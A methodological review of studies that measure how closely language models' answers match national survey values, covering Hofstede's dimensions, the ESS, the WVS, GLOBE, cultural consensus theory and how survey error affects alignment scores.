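Wightman and colleagues measured how much people's alignment scores vary with their country and social background. They scored each of the 50,116 ESS respondents separately against each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They put every question to each model 20 times and used its most common answer. They then tried to predict people's scores from their country and 15 social variables, including education, income, occupation, religion, age group and time spent online.

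Country made a larger difference than any one of these variables. The average score across models was 0.090 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria. The largest gap for a social variable was 0.051, between Protestants, who scored highest, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, who scored lowest. People who lived comfortably on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to get by, while women scored only about 0.01 higher than men. More educated and less religious people also tended to score higher.

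National averages could differ just because some countries have more graduates or more religious people. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix as the whole sample. They estimated how likely a person with given characteristics was to live in each country, then gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country, such as highly educated, secular people in a country with few of them.

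The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest relative drop was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143. The method didn't fully balance religious denomination, so religion may explain somewhat more of the differences than these figures suggest. Results for some countries depended on how the researchers treated people who were very unusual for their country. Israel went from clearly below average to about average under one method but stayed below average under two others.

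Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variance in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22 percent for the other eight models. The 15 social variables together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and the social variables combined explained between 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7). Wightman and colleagues calculated these percentages on people whose scores they hadn't used to fit the predictions, so the figures don't come from overfitting.

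Country and social background therefore provide partly different information, and a researcher who reports only one loses much of the predictive power. But even the best combination left 57 to 72 percent of the variance unexplained, so two people of the same age, religion, education and nationality can still match a model to very different degrees.

These country shares are larger than Hofstede's 4.2 percent, partly because they are based on a different kind of score. Each person's score averages dozens of answers, which cancels some of the randomness in single answers, and it measures closeness to a particular model rather than the person's values.

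An alignment study's choice of questions can also make nations look more or less important. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less on the 21 Schwartz portraits than on the full set of questions, both in absolute terms and relative to the social variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. The full set includes gay rights, climate change and trust in the European Parliament, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to such questions may reflect a country's politics and media. Country's smaller role in the portrait answers fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that countries largely agree on basic values.

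The social patterns were similar across Europe, since allowing them to differ between countries improved the predictions only moderately. Whether this holds elsewhere is unknown. The sample covers 29 European countries and Israel, so it leaves out most of the differences that place countries so far apart on the WVS map.

### Measuring agreement within a country

A national average can hide disagreement, so a score could also measure that disagreement. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) tried this in *Carefully Considering Culture* with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating a group's shared answers without knowing the right ones in advance.

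They began by correlating every respondent's answers with every other respondent's, across all questions on a topic. They then looked for the single pattern that best accounts for these correlations. A respondent whose answers fit this pattern closely gets a high "competence" score, which means agreement with the group, not knowledge. The consensus answer to each question is an average that gives competent respondents more weight. The strength of the consensus is the share of variance that the main pattern explains:

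$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}$$

Here the $\lambda$ values (eigenvalues) measure how much of the variation each pattern accounts for, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest.

Pothugunta and Lalor compared WVS respondents with ten language models on 12 topics. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, the Netherlands, Armenia, Greece and Germany) and five with more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Each model answered six versions of the prompt, giving 60 sets of answers per country. The table shows how often the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, matched the human one, and how much stronger (+) or weaker (−) the models' consensus was than the humans'.

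| Topic | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Consensus strength, less diverse countries | Consensus strength, more diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +0.08 | +0.14 |
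| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually found the right consensus but agreed with each other more than people did. On science and economics, they agreed with each other on answers that often differed from the human consensus. On happiness and well-being, the models agreed with each other less than people in the less diverse countries did. Some questions on this topic were about how often respondents had gone without food, medicine or shelter. If most people in Japan or the Netherlands answer "never", their strong agreement reflects living standards rather than shared values.

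Ethnic diversity made little clear difference. After a correction for testing 12 topics, the more and less diverse groups of countries differed significantly only in the strength of consensus on happiness and well-being. With five countries in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

The comparison of consensus strength is also uneven. The human figures come from hundreds of different people, whereas the 60 sets of model answers come from ten models that were mostly asked, in different words, how someone from the country would answer. If each model treated this as a request for a typical answer, we would expect their answers to agree closely, and that agreement wouldn't show that the models can't describe disagreement when asked to.

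The published formula can also indicate consensus in a divided country. Suppose that half of a country answers four questions on a five-point scale with 1, 5, 1 and 5, while the other half answers 5, 1, 5 and 1. People's answers correlate perfectly within each half and perfectly negatively between the halves. A single pattern explains all of these correlations, so *VE* is 1. The two halves have opposite signs on the pattern, but Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign when they calculate competence, so everyone counts as fully competent. The consensus answer to every question is then 3, which nobody gave. Real countries are less neatly divided, but checking for opposite signs would be a simple safeguard.

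### Matching the average but almost nobody

A score that compares single answers can favour a model that ignores disagreement within a country. Suppose that 60 percent of people say yes to a question and 40 percent say no. A model that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that matches the population by saying yes 60 percent of the time agrees with that person only 52 percent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so it scores lower.

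Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained six small open models on WVS answers. Training raised every model's alignment by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but it lowered the models' diversity scores, which measure how much the answers differ between simulated people from different countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for humans. The average number of different options they used per question also fell, from between 2.1 and 2.7 before training to between 1.1 and 1.7 afterward, compared with 3.6 for people.

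The diversity score compares people in different countries, so it doesn't directly measure lost disagreement within a country. The number of options a model uses per question is more informative, because a model that uses barely more than one can't show much disagreement within any country. Nine of the 12 trained versions also chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

Majority views don't explain every case. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of the respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much". The models would have scored higher with "trust somewhat". The score used by Zhang and colleagues deducts points in proportion to the distance from each person's answer, so an option that more than half of people choose is always the best single answer. The score therefore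 doesn't support their suggestion that "do not trust very much" works as a compromise because it is close to several common answers.

A compromise answer scores well when a country is evenly divided. Suppose 48 percent of the population strongly agrees with a statement (1 on a five-point scale), 48 percent strongly disagrees (5), and 4 percent chooses the midpoint (3). The national average is 3. The table compares a model that always answers 3, a model that always gives the same extreme answer, and a model that gives the three answers in the same proportions as the population.

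| Measure | Always answers 3 | Always answers 1 | Same proportions as the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the national average | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of giving a random person's exact answer | 4% | 48% | 46% |
| Durmus and colleagues' score | 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Liu and colleagues' score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wightman and colleagues' score, averaged over people | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

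The model that always answers 3 matches the national average exactly but differs from the answers of 96 percent of people. The third model gets a perfect result on both scores that compare whole distributions. But the model that always answers 3 ranks first on the person-by-person score, because 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, while 1 is four steps from the answers of nearly half the population.

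A tendency to answer at the midpoint may have affected the real results as well. Wightman and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as models with this tendency, and these two had the highest average scores of the ten models, 0.745 and 0.708. To check its effect, the researchers scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Its scores also differed between social groups, because some groups give more extreme answers than others, but these differences didn't explain the main patterns. The check only concerns differences between groups, so the tendency may still have raised the two models' overall scores.

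Distances on the Inglehart-Welzel map have the same weakness as the first row of the table, because they too use only averages.

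## Do Hofstede's scores measure national culture?

Some studies compare models with Hofstede's country scores rather than with survey answers. These scores describe a country with six numbers, most of them between 0 and 100. One is power distance. Another, individualism, is high where society expects people to look after only themselves and their immediate families. Masculinity, since renamed "motivation towards achievement and success", is high where society values competition and material reward above modesty and care. Uncertainty avoidance is high where people are uneasy with ambiguous situations, long-term orientation where they value thrift and education for the future, and indulgence where they are free to enjoy life.

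Six numbers per country are convenient, but they combine the answers of very different people to different questions over half a century.

### From IBM staff to 102 countries

The first scores come from surveys that IBM ran among its employees in two rounds between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede later picked out questions suitable for comparing national values, although IBM had not designed the questionnaire for that purpose, as Gerlach and Eriksson recount in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021). The surveys covered more than 70 countries, but many samples were small. In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002), the management scholar Brendan McSweeney pointed out that only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds, while 15 had fewer than 200. Pakistan had 37 in the first round and 70 in the second.

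The Arab scores come from similarly few people. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede reports 79 employees in the first round and 62 in the second, from Egypt, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He left these countries out of his 1980 book because the samples were too small, and later combined them into one "Arabic-speaking region".

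The table shows how the published scores have grown since. Most of it is based on *Frequently asked questions*, a page by The Culture Factor (formerly Hofstede Insights), the consultancy that publishes the current scores.

| Published scores | Who answered |
|---|---|
| 40 countries, later 50 countries and three regions | IBM employees |
| 76 countries and regions, in editions since 2001 | IBM employees, and other groups in later replications |
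| Indulgence | Respondents to the World Values Survey |
| Individualism and long-term orientation, revised in 2023 | People in 56 countries surveyed in 2015 and 2016, with later studies extending the list to 102 |

Hofstede's indulgence score is based on WVS questions about happiness, freedom and leisure. A study that scores a model on both indulgence and the WVS therefore partly uses the same data twice.

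Michael Minkov, Hofstede's long-time co-author, led the work behind the 2023 revision. The revised model, often called the Minkov-Hofstede model, keeps only two dimensions, individualism and a reworked long-term orientation. Minkov and Kaasa had failed to replicate masculinity and uncertainty avoidance across 47 countries, yet the consultancy still publishes scores for both.

The revision cut the individualism score of the United States from 91 to 60. The Culture Factor suggests that rising inequality may be one cause. It also concedes that the old score may have been too high because IBM's American staff were mostly white, whereas the new sample reflected the census. Another possible cause is that Minkov's team redefined the dimension and used different questions. The 31-point drop is therefore poor evidence that Americans became less individualistic. But it greatly affects how models are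 scored. A model that put the United States at 90 was 1 point too low before October 2023 and 30 points too high afterwards.

Researchers also need to record which file they used. *Dimension data matrix*, the download page on the Hofstede family's website, offers one version with scores above 100 and another that caps them at 100. Greece scores 112 on uncertainty avoidance in the first and 100 in the second. The consultancy's site also showed outdated scores by mistake in the first week of March 2025.

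### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

McSweeney argued, first, that a few hundred employees of one company can't represent a nation. IBM's staff were mostly well-educated, well-paid men in white-collar jobs. Hofstede replied that he was measuring differences between countries, which requires matched samples rather than representative ones. Members of matched samples are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. IBM was unusually suitable because he could compare the same seven occupational groups in each subsidiary.

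McSweeney's second objection was that matching doesn't isolate national culture. If $c$ is a country's true level on a dimension and $g$ is how far its IBM employees differ from the general population, the measured gap between countries A and B is

$$(c_A - c_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

The second bracket is zero only if IBM's staff were equally unusual in both countries. In a poor country around 1970, an office job at an American computer company was much rarer than in the United States. Suppose the true levels of individualism were 20 in the poor country and 70 in the United States. If IBM staff were 25 points more individualistic than their compatriots in the poor country but 5 points more in the United States, the measured gap would be 30 instead of 50. Matching by occupation can't correct this, because the same job can have a different social position in each country.

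McSweeney also doubted that a few questions about work could reveal a whole culture. Hofstede agreed that surveys shouldn't be the only method, but pointed out that his scores correlated with many other measures, including results from representative national samples. These correlations are his best defence, but McSweeney thought Hofstede had chosen his supporting examples selectively. National wealth may also explain many of the correlations, because rich countries tend to score high on individualism and low on power distance.

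Critics objected that nations aren't culturally uniform. Hofstede replied that nations are often the only units with comparable data, and that using them is better than nothing. His reply is reasonable for comparing countries, although, as discussed earlier, most of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

Later critics added that the data are old. *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006* (Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth, 2017) lists this among the main criticisms of research that uses the scores. Hofstede thought that national differences had centuries-old roots and would change slowly. A 2012 meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues partly supports him, finding that later studies matched his country differences fairly well but that the match weakened over time. Gerlach and Eriksson warn that this result may be too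 favourable, because studies that failed to reproduce his scores may have been harder to publish.

Hofstede and his critics agree that the scores don't describe individuals. His son and co-author Gert Jan Hofstede (2018), in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*, asks readers to spread the word that the questionnaire is "not an individual-level questionnaire". Two answers can be related differently across countries than within them. For example, people in countries where subordinates often fear their boss may on average care less about being consulted, while within each country the employees who see the most fear may care more about being consulted. Adding the two answers together could then make sense for national averages but not for one person.

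### The 2013 questionnaire and its free constant

AI researchers usually ask a model the questions in the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), the latest version of the questionnaire that Hofstede developed so that others could repeat his study. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) contains 24 questions about values and six about the respondent. The values questions have five-point scales, on which 1 means, for example, "of utmost importance" or "strongly agree". Other researchers supply the translations, which the official page, *VSM 2013*, publishes "without quality control".

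Each index uses a country's average answers to four questions. In the table, m07 is the average answer to question 7, and *C* is a constant that can differ between indices.

| Index | Formula | Topics, in the order of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C | Being consulted by the boss; a boss one can respect; fear of contradicting the boss; avoiding having two bosses |
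| Individualism | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C | Job security; time for home life; a job that family and friends respect; interesting work |
| Masculinity | 35(m05 − m03) + 25(m08 − m10) + C | Pleasant colleagues; recognition; a desirable area; promotion |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C | Health; nervousness; managers who lack some answers; never breaking company rules |
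| Long-term orientation | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C | Helping a friend; thrift; national pride; persistent effort |
| Indulgence | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C | Moderation; time for fun; being prevented from doing what one wants; happiness |

Gerlach and Eriksson took the weights for power distance, individualism and indulgence from the official manual. The other three formulas here are copied from *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Other publications give 35 instead of 25 for the second masculinity weight, so it is worth checking the manual before using that index.

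Subtracting one answer from another has an advantage. All four individualism questions use the same scale of importance, so a national habit of calling everything important cancels out. The drawback is that the large weights magnify small errors. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated across questions, the standard error of the power distance index is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{35^2 + 35^2 + 25^2 + 25^2}{n}} = \frac{60.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

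With 50 respondents, the sample size the manual recommends, the margin of error is about 17 points. With 141, the number of Arab employees in the IBM surveys, it would be 10.

The constant *C* shifts all countries' scores by the same amount. Researchers may choose it to bring scores between 0 and 100 or to anchor new results to old ones. The choice does not affect comparisons between countries within one study, but it makes a score's absolute level arbitrary.

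An invented example for power distance shows the effect. A model answers first as a typical Mexican and then as a typical Dutch person. Its average answers to questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 are 2.3, 1.8, 3.1 and 2.5 in the first case, which gives

$$35(2.3 - 1.8) + 25(3.1 - 2.5) + C = 32.5 + C$$

In the second case, the averages are 2.0, 2.1, 2.7 and 2.9, and the result is −8.5 + *C*. The published scores are 81 for Mexico and 38 for the Netherlands, according to AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a list of the older scores.

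| Constant | Model's score for Mexico | Model's score for the Netherlands | Error, Mexico | Error, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | −8.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| 20 | 52.5 | 11.5 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| 47.5 | 80 | 39 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 102.5 | 61.5 | 21.5 | 23.5 |

The same answers can be far from the published scores or almost match them, depending on the constant. The gap between the two countries is 41 points in every row, close to the published gap of 43. A researcher can therefore test whether a model gets the differences between countries right, but not whether it gets any one country's score right. If the researcher chose a separate constant for each country, they could make any set of answers match the published scores exactly.

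Hofstede made much the same point about human studies. When two researchers compared students from seven Arab societies with his old Arab scores, he objected that they had no matched groups from elsewhere. He wrote that new groups can't be expected to reproduce his scores, although they usually reproduce the differences between countries. A language model isn't matched to the IBM employees behind his scores, so it can't be expected to reproduce them either.

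### Do the new questions reproduce the old scores?

Gerlach and Eriksson tested whether the differences reappear with the 2013 questions. They used answers to the individualism, power distance and indulgence scales, collected in 2019 and 2020 from 22,863 people in 57 countries. Students made up 79 percent of the sample, and the average age was 25. The median country had 377 respondents. To see whether a better-matched sample would improve the results, they repeated the consistency test with only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28.

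They measured internal consistency, or how closely the four questions of a scale go together across countries, with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* standardised questions with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Four questions reach that if the average correlation between them is about 0.37. The third column of the table comes from solving this formula for $\bar r$.

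| Scale | Alpha, full sample | Implied average correlation | Alpha, young women students | Correlation with Hofstede's published scores | Correlation with replications from the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.28 | None available |

The four individualism questions are almost unrelated across countries, and the power distance questions tend to give opposite results. Hofstede had dismissed similar results for the 1994 version, arguing that the country scores were valid and the scales must therefore be reliable. A scale can combine unrelated questions and still predict something useful, as the defenders of Welzel's index argued. But its scores should agree with other measures of the same dimension, and these scores hardly do.

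The wording of the new questions is a likely reason. Only one of the four power distance questions, on having two bosses, resembles a question from the original scale. Its correlation with the published scores was 0.54, while those of the other three ranged from −0.11 to 0.14. Among the indulgence questions, the one on happiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, and is also the closest to the WVS questions that the published scores are based on.

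Sampling error is too small to explain the result unless countries barely differ on these scales. With 377 respondents, the standard error for power distance would be about 3 points. The young sample is a more serious concern, because many students have never had a boss. Gerlach and Eriksson checked the sample by comparing its averages on autonomy, a different value, with those of the WVS in 46 countries. The correlation was 0.65, which they considered satisfactory. This suggests that the samples capture real differences between countries, but students may be more typical of their country in their views on what children should learn than in their views on managers. The published individualism scores also predate the 2023 revision, so agreement with the current scores could be better or worse.

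Even if an AI model reproduced these people's answers perfectly, its scores would correlate with the published scores at only 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence.

### GLOBE and Schwartz

GLOBE surveyed managers at local companies in food processing, financial services and telecommunications, so its results don't depend on one multinational's staff. The teachers Schwartz surveyed may be more like the average citizen than managers are, although they too have more schooling than most people.

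Scores with similar names can measure different things. GLOBE asked managers both how their society is and how it should be, and publishes the answers as separate "practices" and "values" scores for each dimension. Its practices score for uncertainty avoidance correlates at about −0.6 with Hofstede's index of the same name. Denmark and Singapore, for example, score low on Hofstede's index (23 and 8) but rank near the top on GLOBE's practices score.

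Much of this disagreement comes from the questions. Hofstede's original index included stress at work, while GLOBE's practices questions are about orderliness and clear rules. People in an orderly society may feel little stress because they face little uncertainty. A model that describes Denmark accurately could therefore score well against one baseline and badly against the other. The projects agree much better on individualism. GLOBE's score for loyalty to family and close groups has a correlation of about −0.8 with Hofstede's individualism index, which is negative because the two scales run in opposite directions.

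GLOBE's practices scores come from managers' descriptions of their society as a whole, so they may also partly reflect national stereotypes, a criticism that Masoud and colleagues cite. A model that had learned the same stereotypes from its training text would score well against this baseline.

The projects also differ in how thoroughly outsiders can check them. According to Beugelsdijk and colleagues, Hofstede's data are available only as country scores, and GLOBE's individual answers aren't public. Schwartz's data on about 70,000 people are available for a small fee. A researcher can therefore calculate margins of error and split-half reliability for Schwartz's samples, but not from Hofstede's or GLOBE's published scores.

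### AI models on Hofstede's dimensions

Masoud and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the 24 questions as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country. Since they didn't have the constants that would anchor the results to the published scores, they compared only the order of the three regions on each dimension. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if the order matches the published one and −1 if it is reversed.

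Avoiding the constants was sensible, but three regions are too few. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess is right a sixth of the time. If the dimensions were independent, the average tau over six of them would typically vary by about 0.26 around zero by chance alone. GPT-4's average of 0.11 is well within that range. GPT-3.5's −0.39 is less clear, and only Llama 2's −0.73, averaged over five dimensions, is hard to attribute to chance.

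The paper's conclusion that GPT-4 was best at Chinese culture is similarly weak. GPT-4 put China in the right position on four of the six dimensions. Guessing would get at least four right about 10 percent of the time, and the paper reports a score for each of three models on each of three regions, nine in all.

The paper also describes its baseline as the findings of the actual VSM 2013 survey, but Gerlach and Eriksson state that the official scores don't come from any revised version of the questionnaire. The models' answers were therefore compared with scores that came largely from a different set of questions. For the Arab countries, the original IBM scores are based on the 141 employees mentioned above.

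Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) did use constants in *CulturePark*. They trained versions of GPT-3.5 on simulated conversations between people from different cultures, then compared the models' VSM answers with Hofstede's data. They write that they "selected proper" constants to anchor the answers to his data. They then calculated the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores, as on the Inglehart-Welzel map but with six dimensions instead of two.

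By this measure, the trained models beat both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the researchers used the published scores to help set the scale on which they compared the models with those scores, and the choice of constant can change which model comes closest. Suppose the published score on a dimension is 60, and two models have 20 and 40 before the constant is added. Adding 10 gives them 30 and 50, so the second is closer, but adding 40 gives them 60 and 80, so the first matches exactly. The paper's description of the method doesn't give the constants, so readers would need the code to check whether the ranking holds with different ones.

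Li and colleagues used the same distance to test whether people could learn about a culture by talking to a model. Twenty-four participants each studied one of six cultures, half of them with GPT-4 and half with a trained model, and then answered the VSM questions themselves. The average distance from Hofstede's scores was 215.6 after learning with GPT-4 and 175.8 with the trained models. If all scores were between 0 and 100, the largest possible distance would be 245, but the distances for Bengali culture were 339.8 and 304.5. Some of the participants' index values must have been far outside that range.

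These results show the problem with applying the VSM to individuals. Each result rests on two people, and changing one answer by one step moves a person's index by 25 to 40 points. If answers to each question had a standard deviation of 1, even two randomly chosen natives of the country would typically be about 116 points from their country's true scores. The 40-point average difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that one model taught better than the other.

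The choice of country adds further uncertainty. Elsewhere in the paper, "Spanish" culture covers Argentina, Mexico and parts of Latin America, but the older published scores for Argentina and Mexico are 38 points apart on the four original dimensions, using the same distance formula.

These results are for models now long out of date, but more recent work faces the same difficulties. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, combined all 24 VSM questions with 39 from the WVS. They tested ten models on 11 countries, with four versions of each prompt and 12 repetitions, for 332,640 responses in total. They warn that the constants make it impossible to compare absolute VSM scores.

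Across both surveys, the models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model which country's perspective to take improved the match with that country's values more than writing the prompt in its language, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Including the WVS is an advantage because the models' answers can be compared directly with people's answers to the same questions. The VSM indices still have the older problems with the baseline, and the only score for Egypt is that of the whole Arab region.

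They also point out that some VSM questions don't suit a language model. Models often refuse to say how nervous they feel or how healthy they are, and an earlier study filled such gaps with the neutral answer 3. The formula for uncertainty avoidance multiplies the difference between these two answers by 40. If both are 3, that term is 40 × (3 − 3) = 0 for every country, and the index depends only on the questions about managers and company rules.

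### What a low correlation can mean

A low correlation between a model's VSM scores and Hofstede's may mean that the model has learned little about how countries differ. It may also mean that the 2013 questions don't measure what Hofstede's scores measure, that his scores are wrong or outdated, or that the model's answers describe ordinary citizens while his scores are based on IBM employees.

The results from the 57 countries make it possible to estimate how much the questionnaire alone matters. Let *q* be the correlation between a model's index values and those of real people answering the same questions, and *v* the correlation between the people's values and the published scores. If the model's errors are unrelated to the published scores, the expected result is

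$$r = q \times v$$

For power distance, *v* is 0.17, so a perfect model (*q* = 1) would get a correlation of 0.17 and a mediocre one (*q* = 0.5) would get 0.09. With about 50 countries, chance alone can easily produce correlations between −0.28 and 0.28, so the study couldn't distinguish these models from each other or from one with *q* = 0. With 11 countries, the range widens to ±0.60.

A high correlation is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised the published scores. Researchers have cited Hofstede's books thousands of times a year for decades, and his scores appear on many websites.

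Comparing the model with people who answered the same VSM questions would avoid most of these problems. Gerlach and Eriksson's data are public and cover 12 of the 24 questions. A researcher could ask a model to estimate the average answer of students in each of the 57 countries, then compare its estimates with the students' actual averages question by question, without constants or indices. The baseline would still be a convenience sample, but researchers would know who had answered and what they had been asked.

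## How much of the survey error reaches the alignment score?

A survey error can grow, shrink or disappear in an alignment score, depending on what the researcher compares. The algebra is simplest for the squared distance between a model's answer and a national average, and most of it also applies to the other scores.

Let *h* be a country's true average on a question, *m* the model's answer, and *d* = *m* − *h* the true gap between them, all in standard deviations of people's answers. The survey figure is

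$$y = h + b + e$$

where *b* is the survey's bias and *e* its sampling error, which is zero on average and has a variance of $SE^2$. The expected squared distance between the model and the survey figure is then

$$E\big[(m-y)^2\big] = (d-b)^2 + SE^2 = d^2 - 2db + b^2 + SE^2$$

Sampling error raises the expected distance by its own variance, whatever the model's answer is. Bias can raise or lower the distance, because it can move the survey figure away from the model's answer or towards it.

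Suppose the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits a country evenly, that gap is 15 percentage points, and a bias of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 points. The table uses effective sample sizes from earlier: 667 for a typical national survey, and 54 for a typical scenario in one society of the everyday-norms study.

| Error in the baseline | Expected squared distance |
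|---|---|
| None | 0.090 |
| Sampling error, effective size 667 | 0.092 |
| Sampling error, effective size 54 | 0.109 |
| Bias of 0.1 away from the model | 0.160 |
| Bias of 0.1 towards the model | 0.040 |

Sampling error adds only 0.0015 in the national sample and 0.019 in the small one, while the bias adds 0.07 or removes 0.05.

These figures are averages over many possible samples. On a single question with an effective sample size of 667, sampling error typically moves the squared distance by about 0.023 in either direction, much more than the average increase of 0.0015. Averaging over many questions reduces this scatter but leaves the increase. If bias is unrelated to the model's gap, the −2*db* terms cancel across questions and only *b*² remains, which is 0.01 in this example. If bias shifts the survey result away from the model on every question, the full 0.07 remains.

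In national samples, bias is usually larger than sampling error. The typical sampling error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is 0.039 for a sample of 667, or about 2 points on an evenly divided question. The two German surveys implied a typical bias of 1.7 points on happiness, only slightly more than their sampling error. But the EVS and the ESS often differed by more than 10 points on the share of people who belong to a religious denomination. A gap of 10 points implies a typical bias of about 7 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, whose square is about 12 times the variance from sampling. In a subgroup of 54 people, the typical sampling error is also nearly 7 points.

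Careless answers cause a further error when researchers compare the model with each respondent, as Wightman and colleagues do. Suppose that everyone in a country holds position 2 on a five-point scale, and the model answers 2. If a tenth of respondents tick an option at random, the average score falls from 1 to 0.972, and interviewing more people won't correct the error. The loss would be smaller in a real population, where people already disagree. But the model will look less aligned with a country that has more careless respondents, or more honest disagreement, even when the country's average answer is the same.

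### Two models on one country

When a researcher scores two models against the same survey figure, both scores contain the same error. Writing *u* = *b* + *e* for the total error, the difference between their squared distances is

$$(m_1-y)^2 - (m_2-y)^2 = (d_1^2 - d_2^2) - 2u\,(m_1-m_2)$$

Subtracting one model's squared distance from the other's cancels the variance that survey error adds to both. The remaining error is proportional to the difference between the models' answers, so survey error affects two models about equally if they give similar answers. With absolute instead of squared distances, the error cancels completely as long as the true average and the survey figure are either both above the two models' answers or both below them.

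Survey error makes the wrong model look closer only if it moves the baseline past the midpoint between the two models' answers. The next table shows how large the error must be to do this, and the chance that sampling error alone is that large.

| Models' true gaps from the country | Error needed to reverse the ranking | Chance, effective size 667 | Chance, effective size 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 and +0.35 | 0.325 | Almost none | 1% |
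| +0.30 and −0.10 | 0.100 | 0.5% | 23% |
| +0.30 and −0.25 | 0.025 | 26% | 43% |

The ranking in the top row is safe from survey bias even though the models are only 0.05 apart, because both overshoot in the same direction. In the bottom row, the models err in opposite directions by nearly the same amount (for example, one is too secular for the country and the other too religious), so a bias of little more than 1 percentage point is enough to reverse their order.

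The same cancellation helps in before-and-after tests of a single model. Wedgwood and colleagues measure how far a prompt moves a model towards a country as the distance between model and country before the prompt minus the distance after it. Both distances use the same or nearly the same survey figures, so the difference is more robust to survey error than either distance alone.

### One model on two countries

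Different countries have different surveys, so their errors don't cancel. For countries A and B, the expected difference is

$$(d_A-b_A)^2 - (d_B-b_B)^2 + SE_A^2 - SE_B^2$$

If the model is equally far from two countries, the one with the noisier survey will look less aligned on average. With a true gap of 0.3 for both countries and effective sample sizes of 667 and 54, the expected squared distances are 0.092 and 0.109. National samples are rarely so unequal. Pew's 2025 polls in Australia and Kenya had effective sample sizes of 1,512 and 430, so the difference would be less than 0.002.

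Opposite biases distort the comparison between countries far more. If the model's true distance from both countries is 0.3, but the survey in country A errs by 0.1 towards the model and the survey in country B by 0.1 away from it, the squared distances become 0.04 and 0.16, a fourfold difference. This could easily happen if, for example, respondents in one country hide their tolerance of homosexuality from an interviewer while those in the other fill in a form alone.

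### Error on the model's side

A model's answers also vary with chance and with the wording of the prompt. If their variance around the model's own average is $\tau^2$, this adds $\tau^2$ to the expected squared distance, just as sampling error in the survey adds $SE^2$. Unlike $SE^2$, $\tau^2$ cancels when a researcher compares one model's distances from different countries, provided the prompt names no country, because the same answers are used for every country. It differs between models, so a model whose answers vary more looks less aligned than one with the same average answer. Averaging *k* independent answers reduces the addition to $\tau^2/k$.

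Nguyen and Ahmad measured this variation for 12 models on the ten items of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They put each question ten times with the same prompt, to see how much the answers vary by chance, and then with 30 different prompts. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated

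$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where the top line adds the standard deviations from chance and from prompt wording. If these are 0.5 and 1.0 points on a ten-point scale and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is 1.2, the ratio is 1.25.

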